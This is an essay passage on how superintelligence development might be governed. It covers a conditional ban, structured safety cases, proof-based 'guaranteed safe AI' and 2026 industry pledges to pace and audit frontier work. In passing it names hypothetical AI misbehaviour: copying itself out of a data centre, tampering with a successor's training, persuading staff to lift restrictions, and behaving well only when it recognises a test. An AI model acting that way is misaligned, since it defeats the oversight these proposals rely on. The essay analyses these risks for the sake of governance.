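Under the two conditions, scientists would judge how large the risk is and the public would decide whether to take it. This division is sensible because expertise in machine learning doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much danger other people should live with. However, the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, what probability of catastrophe counts as safe, or which public has to agree. Surveys and referendums could provide evidence of public support, though the results might depend on whether the question mentioned cures for cancer or human extinction.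 Repeated surveys of scientists could provide evidence of consensus. By that measure, the first condition was far from being met in 2023, when more than a third of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Both conditions have to be met before the system exists, since the ban covers development. That avoids holding a dangerous system while people decide what to do with it, but it also rules out the evidence that Bostrom expects to be most informative. Scientists would have to reach agreement by studying weaker systems and reasoning about designs, and if they never agreed, the ban would become permanent. Supporters of the statement can reply that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to build the system, as it does on a company that wants to sell a new drug. The comparison helps up to a point, but a takeover of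 the world can't be tested on a small scale first, the way a drug can be tested on a few dozen volunteers.

Enforcing a ban would create its own dangers. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, including countries cheating in secret, an exemption that moves the work into the military, and a system of control that becomes totalitarian. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these are, so his list is a reason to design a ban carefully but doesn't show how much harm one would do.

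### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long written them for regulators. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapt the method to advanced AI and sort the arguments into four groups. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

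Suppose a company wants to use a new AI system for its own research for six months. It claims that the system can't cause a catastrophe in that setting because it can't copy itself out of the data centre, tamper with its successor's training, or persuade staff to remove its restrictions. Each of these three claims needs evidence, such as results from an outside team that tried to make the controls fail. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest claim instead of arguing about whether AI is dangerous in general.

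The first argument cannot be used for a superintelligence, because its abilities are the reason for building it. The argument from control weakens as the system becomes more capable than its controllers. Much would then depend on showing that the system is trustworthy, but good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of that if the system can recognise a test. The fourth argument relies on the advisers, who must first be shown to be trustworthy themselves.

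Testing alone also can't establish a very low failure rate without a very large number of trials. If a system passes 300 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent per trial. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, all resembling the real situation, and no such series exists for a one-off transition.

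The developer usually writes the safety case, so its value depends on who reviews it and whether they can refuse approval. Reviewers also need a risk limit set by someone other than the developer. The limit has to cover all developers' systems together, because ten releases that each carry an independent 1 per cent risk of catastrophe carry a combined risk of nearly 10 per cent. Before building a system, engineers can draft the argument and decide what results would make them stop, but they can collect most of the evidence only once the system exists. A review before public release may therefore come after months of internal use.

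### Proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a stronger kind of evidence, a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification states what must not happen. The verifier produces a proof, or another certificate that people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

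For an AI that manages a power grid, the world model describes power stations, cables and demand. The specification requires that the chance of a national blackout in any year stay below one in a million. The verifier must prove that the AI's control rules meet this limit. If it succeeds, nobody needs to trust the AI or the company, since another computer can check the proof.

People still have to judge the other two parts, the world model and the specification. A proof about the grid doesn't cover the case where the AI persuades an engineer to change the settings, unless the world model includes engineers and what might persuade them. A sufficiently complete model may be possible for a narrow machine with a limited set of actions. For a superintelligence that advises governments, the model would need to predict how people respond to arguments that no human has yet thought of, and the specification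 would need to define harm without leaving out anything important. A proof based on a faulty model could be worse than admitting ignorance, because it would look like certainty.

This approach appeals to planners because researchers can do much of the work, such as writing and criticising models and specifications, before superintelligence exists. They could also require a future system to submit proofs with its plans, and they could reject any plan that failed the check. Safety would then depend more on the checker than on the system's motives. The final proof would still have to wait for the actual system or its plans, and people could use the system safely only for tasks they had managed to model.

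### Pledges to pace and audit

The commitments AI companies made in September 2026 are less ambitious and easier to carry out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman agreed and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, the newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

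Outsiders could soon check compliance with much of this, including whether evaluators have desks, passwords and access to the newest internal systems, and whether staff follow the company's own rules. But a company whose rules permit a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe could pass such an audit. Auditing provides evidence about risk and honesty, but passing an audit becomes a condition for going ahead only when somebody sets a limit on risk and gives the auditor, a regulator or the board the power to enforce it. It also matters who appoints and pays the auditor, and whether an evaluator who finds something alarming may tell the public.

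One advantage of these measures over the other proposals is that they can begin before superintelligence exists and continue while companies build it. An embedded evaluator could see a system during training, before a reviewer waiting for the finished safety case knew anything about it.

Pacing is harder than auditing because a company that slows down gives up its competitive position. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates the present lead at a few months, with no clear leader, so a company acting alone could pause only briefly. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects are level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.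 The two governments would still have to agree beforehand on what evidence would allow training to resume.
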